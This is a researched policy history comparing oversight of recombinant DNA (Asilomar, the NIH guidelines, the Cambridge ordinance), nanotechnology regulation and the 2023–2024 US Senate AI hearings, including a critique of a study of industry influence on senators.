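The conference to decide whether to end the pause met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Nearly all those who weren't journalists were molecular biologists, and Berg had settled the final list. Reporters had to hold their stories until the conference ended. The lawyer Alexander Capron, one of the few outsiders, recalled fifty years later that fear had prompted the meeting but that the people there were mostly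 stirred by "how exciting it will be to do the work" (Michigan Public, 2025).

The organisers confined the agenda to the safety of laboratory workers, the public and the environment. They left out biological weapons, changes to human genes and the ethics of either. Berg and Maxine Singer, another organiser, say the omission was deliberate, because time was short and such uses seemed remote. On the third morning, participants received an open letter in which Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, insisted that decisions "must not be made without public participation". The participants never formally discussed the letter.

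That evening a panel of lawyers discussed the negligence suits and workers' compensation claims that might follow if somebody fell ill. One suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with the final say over laboratory rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. Berg similarly writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) that the participants had a stake in not "leaving the rules for conducting the research to be set by others".

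The organisers stayed up that night drafting a statement. The conference adopted it on the last morning by a show of hands, with only four or five against, though Cohen protested that he could not vote for wording he had not seen. The new NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Scientists whom Berg had picked wrote this national policy in four days without the involvement of any elected official.

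### The NIH guidelines

The published version of the statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), tied the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Containment was to be strictest at first, and scientists would revise it as they learned more. They were to defer some experiments, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

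The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes their two scales of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. P3 required negative air pressure to keep air from flowing out of the laboratory. Biological containment depended on weakening the bacteria. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, which rarely colonises the human bowel. EK2 meant a crippled version of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 meant a crippled version that had also been tested by feeding it to animals. A laboratory could sometimes trade one kind of containment for the other. For random fragments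 of primate DNA, for example, it could use P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

At first the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH money. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that other federal agencies soon adopted them for the work they funded. Violators could lose their funding, which would ruin most university laboratories but did not threaten companies that had never had a grant. Most companies said they would comply voluntarily. The NIH also had a conflict of interest, since it was policing research that it paid for and wanted to succeed.

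### Cambridge asks its own questions

The first serious lay review took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University planned to build a P3 laboratory. Some Harvard biologists objected, and a local weekly newspaper reported the quarrel. The City Council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976, before overflow crowds. MIT's transcript, *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), records Mayor Alfred Vellucci telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were lay people.

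At the second hearing, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month pause on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the pause and also asked for a citizens' board to study the question. Some people wanted the board to have equal numbers of supporters and opponents, with a few neutral members. The Cambridge City Manager (1976) rejected that mix in his letter to the council, saying it was likely to produce antagonism.

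He instead chose residents with no experience in biological research. According to Cambridge Day, the seven included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development. They met twice a week for four months and ran their meetings like a jury. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

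The Cambridge City Council made most of their recommendations law in February 1977. The ordinance required each institution to write a manual of its procedures, submit it to a new Cambridge Biohazards Committee and train its laboratory staff. It also covered companies, which the NIH could not regulate. Mayor Vellucci proposed a complete ban at the same meeting. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the ban failed and that Vellucci then voted for the ordinance along with everyone else.

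The board considered the evidence calmly, and for longer than most legislators would, although many scientists had expected lay people to panic. But Cambridge was unusual in having two great universities, and the side that favoured the research also made the more polished case. The delay led Thomas Maniatis, a Harvard biologist, to leave and do his experiments at Cold Spring Harbor. The ordinance did not drive the industry away, however. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, moved to Cambridge a few years later, and hundreds of others followed.

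### Sixteen bills and no statute

Early in 1977, many researchers wanted Congress to set a single federal standard because they feared that other towns would follow Cambridge and each adopt different rules. A federal law would also fill a legal gap, since an interagency committee had found that existing statutes did not cover all recombinant DNA research (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977). The workplace safety law exempted state employers, including state universities, and the new law on toxic chemicals exempted scientific experiments.

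By the usual count, members of Congress introduced sixteen bills over the next few years. Seven were before a single House subcommittee in March 1977. The proposals ranged from a study to a ban on all the research until someone had assessed the risk. Most would have kept the NIH's safety standards and changed who enforced them.

Senator Edward Kennedy went furthest among the sponsors of the major bills. *Germ Line Gene Editing* quotes his earlier complaint that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy and "making it in private". His bill, S. 1217, would have created an eleven-member national commission, including six non-biologists, to set standards and license laboratories, with about 50 federal inspectors. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that the Senate committee wanted a separate commission because the health department included the NIH, which financed much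 of the research. Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission for a similar reason three years before. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, the Kennedy commission could have revoked a laboratory's licence or imposed fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation.

Representative Paul Rogers's bill, *H. R. 7897* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1977), left authority with the health department and its local biohazard committees. Its text shows how hard it was to write a disclosure rule for competitive research. Scientists could keep their hypotheses and experimental designs confidential, and an official who leaked them could go to prison for a year. But the health secretary had to release information if the public needed protection from an unreasonable risk, and committees of Congress could see everything.

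The scientists then changed sides and organized against the Kennedy bill. Harlyn Halvorson of Brandeis University assembled a coalition of more than two dozen scientific societies with about 500,000 members. They accepted federal rules in principle but objected that the bill would create an unnecessary bureaucracy and give lay people too much power. The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* describes how Harvard hired a registered lobbyist, joined other universities in a group known as "Friends of DNA" and drafted its own bill. The universities particularly wanted a clause that would preempt stricter local laws, but environmental groups opposed it.

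Some of the lobbyists had raised the original alarm. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that a law was approaching just as they became convinced the work was safe. According to Distillations, a television interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out. He said it had been right at the time, but he did not know what he would say if he had to do it over again.

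New evidence supported their change of mind. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had wanted even tighter restrictions in 1974. He spent the next few years building a weakened strain of *E. coli*, and by April 1977 he had concluded that putting foreign DNA into *E. coli* K-12 posed no danger. That June, specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that adding foreign genes would not make K-12 capable of causing an epidemic. In September, Cohen circulated results suggesting that bacteria can join DNA from different species on their own. Kennedy cited Cohen's work when he withdrew support for his own bill later that month.

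The House kept working on legislation without him. A new bill, H.R. 11192, cleared two committees in the spring of 1978, but neither it nor S. 1217 ever reached the floor. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) attributes this partly to animosity between the chairmen of the main House committee and the subcommittee shaping the bill. So the new evidence was probably not enough on its own to stop a law. It gave a well-organised lobby a respectable argument, but delay and personal dislike also helped block the bills.

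Judging by hearings alone, recombinant DNA received very deep scrutiny. Johnson lists four committees that held 19 days of hearings in 1977, with nearly 2,700 printed pages of record, but no statute resulted. The pressure may still have affected the NIH. In December 1978 the health department added 14 members to the NIH's advisory committee, six of them non-biologists, and the revised guidelines required the committee to debate proposed changes in public.

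### From safety to competitiveness

The same revision relaxed the guidelines for the first time. In January 1980 the NIH lowered containment for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted most of them. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary and abolishing the penalties. In February 1982 the committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

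By then Congress was asking about industry, and committees held hearings on industrial applications in 1980 and on the commercialisation of university research in 1981. In June 1980 the Supreme Court had ruled five to four that inventors could patent a living organism, and that October shares of Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, more than doubled within an hour of going on sale. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, found that early fears of dangerous new microbes were largely ill-founded, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Promise and challenge of genetics*.

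The office's next big study, *Commercial Biotechnology* (1984), examined international competition and found that the United States led the world but could not count on staying ahead, with Japan likely to be its strongest competitor. It ranked finance, government research funding and trained staff as the most important competitive factors and placed health and safety regulation in a second tier, so it gives opponents of regulation less support than its subject suggests. The NIH had already relaxed most of its laboratory rules by 1982, so competition with Japan does not explain that change. It is more likely to have influenced decisions about genetically engineered products outside the laboratory.

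Those decisions became urgent in 1983, when the NIH approved a field test of bacteria that University of California scientists had altered to protect potatoes from frost. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering, sued. In 1985 Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had written the Calvert Cliffs ruling on nuclear plants, held that the NIH had not properly considered the environmental effects, and the court kept the test on hold. As in the nuclear case, a general environmental law let outsiders challenge a decision after specialised oversight had excluded them.

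The Reagan administration responded with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, published in June 1986. It created no new agency and asked Congress for no new statute. Under existing laws, the Food and Drug Administration would regulate engineered drugs and foods, the Department of Agriculture plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and certain microbes. In general, regulators were to evaluate a product and its use, regardless of how it was made. The Coordinated Framework aimed for adequate safety, but also enough flexibility to "avoid impeding the growth of an infant industry".

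Nine years earlier, another interagency committee had concluded that existing laws were not enough. The two conclusions can be reconciled because the earlier committee was thinking mainly about research and the later one mainly about products, for which the government already had strong powers. But the product laws were a poor fit for some engineered organisms, and the agencies did not always cooperate. Fredrickson reports that by 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend meetings of the committee meant to coordinate them.

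### Prudence, or control?

Berg and Singer consider the episode a success. They argue that because scientists spoke up against their own interest, the public trusted them, and officials were willing to adopt rules that started strict and could loosen as evidence came in. Scientists have since done many millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Berg and Singer also count it as a benefit that "restrictive national legislation was avoided".

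For the critics, that last benefit is a large part of the problem. Sheldon Krimsky, the urban scholar on the Cambridge board, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that scientists had reduced a broad social question to a technical one about laboratory accidents. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that they then controlled the evidence that settled it. She pointed out that an optimistic letter about the Falmouth meeting reached Washington well before the proceedings did, and that some participants had been reassured only about epidemics, and still worried that K-12 might pass genes to other bacteria. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha made a related complaint in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015): the experts at Asilomar had decided for everybody else which questions counted. (The section on the Senate's AI hearings takes up the similar worry about company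 executives as expert witnesses.)

Fredrickson, who admired the Asilomar conference, says it is unfair to judge it by what later experiments showed about safety, and that applies to praise as much as to blame. It is fairer to ask whether the participants left out something they could have considered at the time. Berg writes that the organisers expected to deal with other issues as they became "imminent and estimable". That is a reasonable defence on ethics, since gene therapy in humans was years away. It is much weaker on weapons, because the Soviet Union was already starting a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons, in breach of a treaty it had just signed. When the NIH committee considered a ban on such work in 1982, it decided that the treaty was enough.

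The critics' case is weaker if they mean that scientists simply got their way. The 1976 guidelines were a real burden on the people who wrote them, and the committee rejected Baltimore's attempt to make them voluntary. Kennedy's commission probably would not have made anyone safer, given what researchers soon learned about K-12, but it would have left an independent body in place for the harder questions that arose later about releasing organisms and altering people.

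The argument over Asilomar continued at its fiftieth anniversary in February 2025. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, wrote beforehand that Asilomar's real legacy was the model of scientists governing themselves, more than any particular rule. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, told readers who use insulin to be grateful for genetic engineering and for Asilomar. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* records that the organisers invited a broader group than Berg had, and that the programme covered biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms. Jon Cohen (2025), in *Fifty years after ‘Asilomar,’ scientists meet again to debate biotech’s modern-day threats*, reports that one night some 75 people threw sand into a pit on the beach in a "burial ceremony" for the 1975 meeting. The campaign group Inf’OGM complained that the participants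 failed to agree on a joint statement, though this was always going to be harder than in 1975 because the agenda was wider and no single group was in charge of it.

| | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | Kennedy bill, 1977 (never passed) | Coordinated Framework, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom do the overseers hear?** | Mainly molecular biologists; more lay members from 1978 | Both sides, before a board of lay residents | A commission with a majority of non-biologists | Companies and scientists, with public comment on many decisions |
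| **What must developers disclose?** | Details of experiments, to the NIH and local committees | A manual of procedures, to a city committee | Enough for licensing and inspection | Safety data on products that need approval; much of it stays confidential |
| **What can the overseer stop or correct?** | Funding; nothing at a company without federal money | Any recombinant DNA work in the city | Any laboratory, by revoking its licence | Many products, under the law for each type |
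| **Is it independent of promoters?** | No; the NIH paid for the research | Largely, though Harvard and MIT were powerful neighbours | Yes, by design | Partly; the Agriculture Department also promotes farming |
| **How much time does it take?** | Two years from the letter to the guidelines, then regular revision | About seven months | Two years of congressional debate, without a vote by either house | About two years to write; then product by product |

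## Nanotechnology: large promises, "grey goo" and slow rules on materials

Nanotechnology is work with matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Materials can behave differently at this scale. Gold in a ring or a coin hardly reacts with anything, but gold particles this small can be useful catalysts.

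The biologists who paused their work in 1974 worried about experiments they already knew how to do. The nanotechnology catastrophe that politicians heard about, however, required a machine nobody could build. Products already on sale posed a more ordinary danger, because some of the very small particles in them might be toxic.

### One word, two technologies

Eric Drexler, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, popularised the word "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He used it to mean molecular assemblers, machines that would build objects by positioning reactive molecules precisely. An assembler could in principle build another assembler. Drexler expected these machines to end pollution and greatly lengthen human life, but he also warned that self-copying machines could escape control and turn living things into more copies of themselves, a scenario known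 as grey goo. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explains that he had feared the public would be too enamoured of the benefits to think about the risks.

Most of the researchers who later adopted the word "nanotechnology" were chemists, physicists and materials scientists. They made fine powders, thin coatings, smaller electronic parts and carbon nanotubes (rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms), none of which can copy itself.

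The second group received the funding. On 21 January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates research across federal agencies. Its founding document, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative: Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution* (2000), proposed raising federal spending from $270 million to $495 million in a single year. It listed possible results such as a device the size of a sugar cube that could hold the whole Library of Congress, and materials ten times as strong as steel at a fraction of the weight. It also appealed to rivalry, noting that nearly twice as much research was under way abroad as in the United States.

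Clinton said that some of the goals might take 20 years or more, a caveat that most hype omits. The White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) predicted changes in how "almost everything", from vaccines to computers to car tyres, is designed and made. Legislators readily repeated the promise. By May, according to AIP's *Administration and Congress See Promise in Nanotechnology* (2000), Senator Evan Bayh was making much the same prediction in nearly the same words, with building materials in place of tyres.

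The New Atlantis, an American journal, argued in 2004 that politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision and would have cared much less about "stain-free nano-pants". That is hard to prove, but the founding document did promise products built "from atoms and molecules", so the chemists benefited because their work resembled Drexler's vision, a resemblance they were soon anxious to deny.

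Safety was a small part of the plan. The first budget allotted $28 million, under 6% of the total, to ethical, legal and social questions and workforce training combined. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had no line in the funding table. *Environmental risks of nanotechnology* (Dunphy Guzman, 2006) found that federal environmental research on nanotechnology from 2000 to 2004 was limited and favoured ways the technology might help the environment.

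### Grey goo enters politics

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology posed a danger that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might copy themselves. He wanted humanity to give up some lines of research. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, about a deadly swarm of tiny robots, brought a similar fear to a much larger audience.

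In 2002 the ETC Group, a campaign organisation based in Canada, asked governments for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Its case relied heavily on the fact that hardly anyone had studied what manufactured particles do in the body. The group also wrote about runaway replication, and newspapers tended to cover the proposal as a story about grey goo.

In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was alarmed about nanotechnology and wanted the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to look into it. Prost (2006) writes in *Nanosciences et nanotechnologies* that Charles, influenced by Crichton's novel, raised the possibility that grey goo would wipe out life on Earth. In July 2004, after the grey goo story had circulated for over a year, Charles wrote that he had never used the term and did not believe in planet-eating robots. He compared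 the risk to thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects.

### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

Scientists who depended on the new funding wanted grey goo out of the discussion. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had won a Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes and had campaigned for a national research programme. On 1 December 2003, Chemical & Engineering News printed four letters between him and Drexler. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced them as two of nanotechnology's biggest advocates.

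Smalley had argued that a machine placing one atom would also have to control all the neighbouring atoms. It would need many "fingers", which would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler called this a straw man because his proposed assemblers would need no fingers. They would bring whole reactive molecules together, as enzymes do in a cell.

Smalley then asked how an enzyme-like tool would manage without water. Known enzymes work in water, and living things do not make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Tiny conveyors and arms would hold molecules in fixed positions, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction, and that very few things could be made reliably this way. They disagreed about whether mechanical positioning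 could replace an enzyme's subtler guidance, and neither had an experiment to settle it.

The letters were also about public opinion and money. Smalley had judged essays by Houston schoolchildren and found that nearly half of those he read assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler suspected that Smalley was denying the danger to protect research funding. But Drexler, who had come up with the grey goo scenario, wanted vigorous research too. He used the idea of a race to argue for speed, writing that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament".

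### What Congress required

Two days after the letters appeared, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act (2003) became law. It authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. The EPA's share was $24.8 million, or 0.7%.

At a House hearing that April, the chemist Vicki Colvin, who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice, had warned that without safety research the field could suffer the kind of backlash that had hit genetically modified food. The Act ordered research into ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the use of nanotechnology in developing AI that exceeds human capacity. It also called for public discussion through events such as citizens' panels, and commissioned a one-time study of whether responsible development needed standards or guidelines in areas including self-replicating machines.

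The Act gave no agency new power to demand safety tests or keep a product off the market. It placed no requirements on companies and reserved no minimum share of funding for safety. The President was to choose the advisory panel "primarily" from universities and industry, and one of the panel's duties was to judge whether the programme was helping to maintain American leadership.

Drexler's supporters wanted the Act to ask for a study of molecular manufacturing, as an earlier House version had. The final Act instead asked for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists were already using in which molecules arrange themselves. In its 2006 report, the National Research Council considered Drexler's proposals anyway and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve.

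### The British report of 2004

In June 2003 Britain's science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The campaign group Corporate Watch (2004) thought he hoped to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe.

The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, published on 29 July 2004, discussed self-replicating machines in an annex and found no prospect of them in the foreseeable future. It concentrated on free nanoparticles, meaning particles loose in a powder, a liquid or the air, which are much more likely to reach someone's lungs than a nanotube sealed inside a tennis racket. The report recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances even when they already knew the same chemical in a coarser form. It also recommended that an independent scientific committee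 assess nanoparticles before companies put them in products such as cosmetics, and that labels list them.

It also proposed a research centre on their effects, at £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years. The government accepted many of the recommendations but declined to pay for the centre. In 2007 its science advisers found that Britain had been spending about £600,000 a year on research into the toxicity of nanomaterials.

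### How much went on safety

A fine powder tends to be more reactive than a coarse one because it has far more surface area per gram. Small particles can also enter places that larger ones cannot, including cells. In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues injected long, stiff carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and saw inflammation and scarring like that caused by asbestos. Short or tangled nanotubes did not have this effect, so a single safety verdict on all "nanomaterials" would be almost meaningless.

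The NNI reported that federal agencies spent $37.7 million on research into the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology in fiscal year 2006, about 3% of their $1.3 billion nanotechnology spending. *Nanotechnology* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that 22 of the 119 projects in that total were mainly about something else, such as using nanotechnology to clean up pollution. Without them, the share falls to a little over 2%. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, counted only projects "highly relevant" to risk and got $13 million, or 1%. According to *Europe spends nearly twice as much as US on nanotech risk research* (2008), the group also found that the United States was well behind Europe in this spending.

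The government disputed this. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Fact Sheet* (2010) put American spending at $254 million over five years and called the country the world leader. Much of the disagreement is about which projects count, and GAO's findings on that point support the critics. At a House hearing in April 2008, Maynard (2008), the Washington group's chief scientist, asked for at least 10% of the nanotechnology research budget to go to safety research. The House passed a bill that year to put one official in charge of coordinating the safety work, but the Senate never voted on it.

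Spending on risk research rose, but the increase did not last. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) reports $90 million for 2010, about 5% of the total, though for 18% of the projects it was unclear that risk was the main subject. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) puts "responsible development", which covers safety research and some wider social questions, at 2.4% of spending in 2024 and 1.1% of the request for 2026. The request would cut nanotechnology funding at the institute that studies dangers to workers from $10.5 million in 2024 to zero. Counting that request, the United States has put nearly $47 billion into the NNI since 2001.

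### From volunteers to rules

American chemical law defines a substance mainly by its molecular structure, largely regardless of particle size. The EPA therefore treated a nanoscale version of a chemical already on its list as an existing chemical, exempt from the review given to new ones. It did review carbon nanotubes as new chemicals and restricted how some companies could make and use them, so the United States had partial oversight without a rule specific to nanomaterials.

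In January 2008 the EPA invited companies to volunteer information about the nanomaterials they made. After a year, 29 companies and trade associations had submitted information on 123 materials, and only four companies had agreed to help develop new test data. The agency estimated that the submissions left out about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. Companies gained little by taking part and faced no penalty for staying out. GAO reported that by then the Washington group had identified more than 500 consumer products that might contain nanomaterials.

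Berkeley, California, had acted sooner, requiring businesses in December 2006 to report which nanomaterials they handled and what they knew about the materials' toxicity. Cambridge had similarly acted on recombinant DNA while Congress was still debating it.

The EPA published a rule in January 2017 requiring manufacturers and processors to report once on each nanoscale material, giving its identity, quantity, uses, likely exposure and any safety data they already have. The rule does not require new tests, and it exempts many small firms.

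European rules go further. A cosmetics law adopted in November 2009 requires companies to mark nanomaterials with the word "nano" on the ingredients list and, in many cases, to notify the European Commission six months before a product goes on sale. The Commission can ask its scientific committee to assess the material. In 2024 the Commission banned several nanomaterials from cosmetics, including forms of gold, platinum and silver, because the committee had safety concerns that companies had not resolved. Since 2020, REACH, the EU's general chemicals law, has required separate safety information on the nanoscale forms of a substance.

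| Rule | Date | Years since Clinton's announcement | Years since the Royal Society report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU cosmetics law adopted | November 2009 | 10 | 5 |
| EU cosmetics law applies | July 2013 | 13½ | 9 |
| EPA reporting rule takes effect | August 2017 | 17½ | 13 |
| REACH requirements on nanoscale forms apply | January 2020 | 20 | 15½ |

The promise of nanotechnology brought in money in one budget cycle, while rules on the materials took one or two decades. Some of that delay is defensible, because regulators in 2000 could not have written a sensible test for particles that nobody knew how to measure. GAO reported as late as 2012 that nanomaterials were too varied for general predictions. No one has traced a large outbreak of illness to these materials, but that is only partly reassuring, because asbestos diseases can take decades to appear.

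### Did grey goo distract, or help?

The wording of the 2003 Act is the best evidence that the doom scenario drew attention away from toxicity. The section on the study of responsible development lists self-replicating machines, encryption and the enhancement of human intelligence, but not toxic particles. Drexler himself called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" in 2004, but he meant a distraction from economic and strategic competition and did not mention toxicity.

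The dates do not fit this explanation well. The White House drew up its first budget, with no line for the EPA, before Joy's essay appeared. The slow pace also outlasted the scare. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2016) lists the three topics that had particularly occupied Congress as research funding, competitiveness and safety, with no mention of replicators, and the EPA had still not finished its reporting rule. Industry's reluctance to volunteer data, gaps in older chemical laws and the difficulty of the science explain more of the delay. (The section on experiments and counts tests crowding out as a general claim.)

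The opposite view is that the scare led to public dialogue and safety research that would not otherwise have happened. There is some evidence from Britain for the claim about dialogue. Sainsbury commissioned the study within two months of the stories about Prince Charles, and the scientists he chose used it to raise a danger he had not been emphasising. The citizens' panels in the 2003 Act may also have been partly a response to public unease, although officials were also thinking of the revolt against genetically modified food.

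There is much less evidence that fear of grey goo led to research funding. Colvin's centre was already studying the effects of nanoparticles in 2003, and the British government refused to fund the centre its advisers wanted. American funding increased only several years later, after auditors and specialists had pressed for it because of concerns about toxicity. Grey goo probably helped prompt an early public inquiry in Britain, but the people who secured funding and rules mostly based their case on the risks of nanoparticles.

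| | US programme under the 2003 Act | EPA rule, 2017 | EU cosmetics law and REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom do the overseers hear?** | Mainly universities and industry, with some public panels | Companies, campaigners and others, through public comment | Companies and scientific committees, with public consultation |
| **What must developers disclose?** | Nothing; agencies report their own spending | Identity, quantity, uses, exposure and existing safety data, once; companies can claim confidentiality | Nano-ingredients on cosmetics labels; safety data on nanoscale forms under REACH |
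| **What can the overseer stop or correct?** | Only the research it funds | Nothing under this rule; the EPA can act under its other powers | Sale of a substance without the required data; unsafe cosmetic ingredients |
| **Is it independent of promoters?** | No; the same programme promotes the technology and studies its risks | Largely | Largely, though companies supply much of the evidence |
| **How much time does it take?** | Under a year to pass; outside reviews every three years at first | Nearly two years from proposal to rule, after a failed voluntary scheme | Several years to write; continuing review of substances |

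## The Senate's AI hearings and the executive order of 2023 to 2024

Most nanotechnology researchers wanted talk of catastrophe kept out of the discussion, but in AI some of the loudest warnings of 2023 came from the people building the technology. OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. The following March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Nearly 34,000 people had signed it by December, according to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction, which the president of the European Commission soon took up (see the section on the European Union's AI Act). Its signers included top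 executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*.

On 16 May 2023, between the letter and the statement, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the first of six hearings on AI oversight. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican.

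### Three shared beliefs

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined all six hearings, which ran until September 2024 and produced about 15 hours of testimony. Leach looked for beliefs about AI that industry witnesses voiced and senators accepted. Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped the testimony into themes, using whole statements, usually about three lines long, instead of single words or sentences.

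The paper's text says in one place that 21 people testified and in another that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants. Its appendix lists 21 names across six hearings. By the appendix's labels, eight of them represented technology companies, and three of those eight ran small firms that make or detect synthetic voices and video. The number rises to thirteen if it includes everyone with a past or present tie to the industry, even former insiders who came to criticise it. The rest were mostly academics and media executives. Leach therefore overstates the industry's presence in writing that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", although nobody testified for a labour union or a civil rights organisation.

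One shared belief is that AI will bring vast benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and deal with climate change, but added that current systems could not do this. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed the same two examples among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat.

Leach also finds a belief that AI is inevitable. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. The remaining belief, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests and that regulation should follow an American, market-driven model. Rijul Gupta, who ran the company Deep Media, warned against copying China's approach to regulation, and Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese AI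 that would reinforce the Communist Party's values.

Only in the example about benefits did a senator clearly take the idea from a witness. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, four months before Dally did, and Coons spoke about China at that same hearing, while Gupta did not testify until the fifth. The senators may still have picked up these ideas from industry, since Blumenthal thanked the first witnesses for also meeting privately with senators, but the hearings cannot show that. Booker and Coons may equally have been repeating what most people in Washington already thought.

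The study also has no comparison group, such as hearings on another technology or AI hearings with different witnesses, so it cannot show that these witnesses made senators more optimistic or fatalistic. Leach set out to find framings that served industry, and gives examples without counting how often they occurred or how often someone objected. It also doesn't connect what senators said to what they later proposed or voted for.

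That last gap matters because Leach concludes that belief in inevitability ruled out serious regulation. The second hearing offers some support for this, since Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of the three witnesses that day, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter asking for one. But Leach also says that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI development or limit the companies' power. The record of the first hearing and Blumenthal's later proposals contradict this.

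### How extinction came up

At the first hearing, Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and called the loss of jobs "my biggest nightmare". Altman answered the question about jobs and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". He said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" only after Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was also testifying, pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. The exchange, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, is nearly the reverse of crowding out, because a senator turned a warning about extinction into a question about employment.

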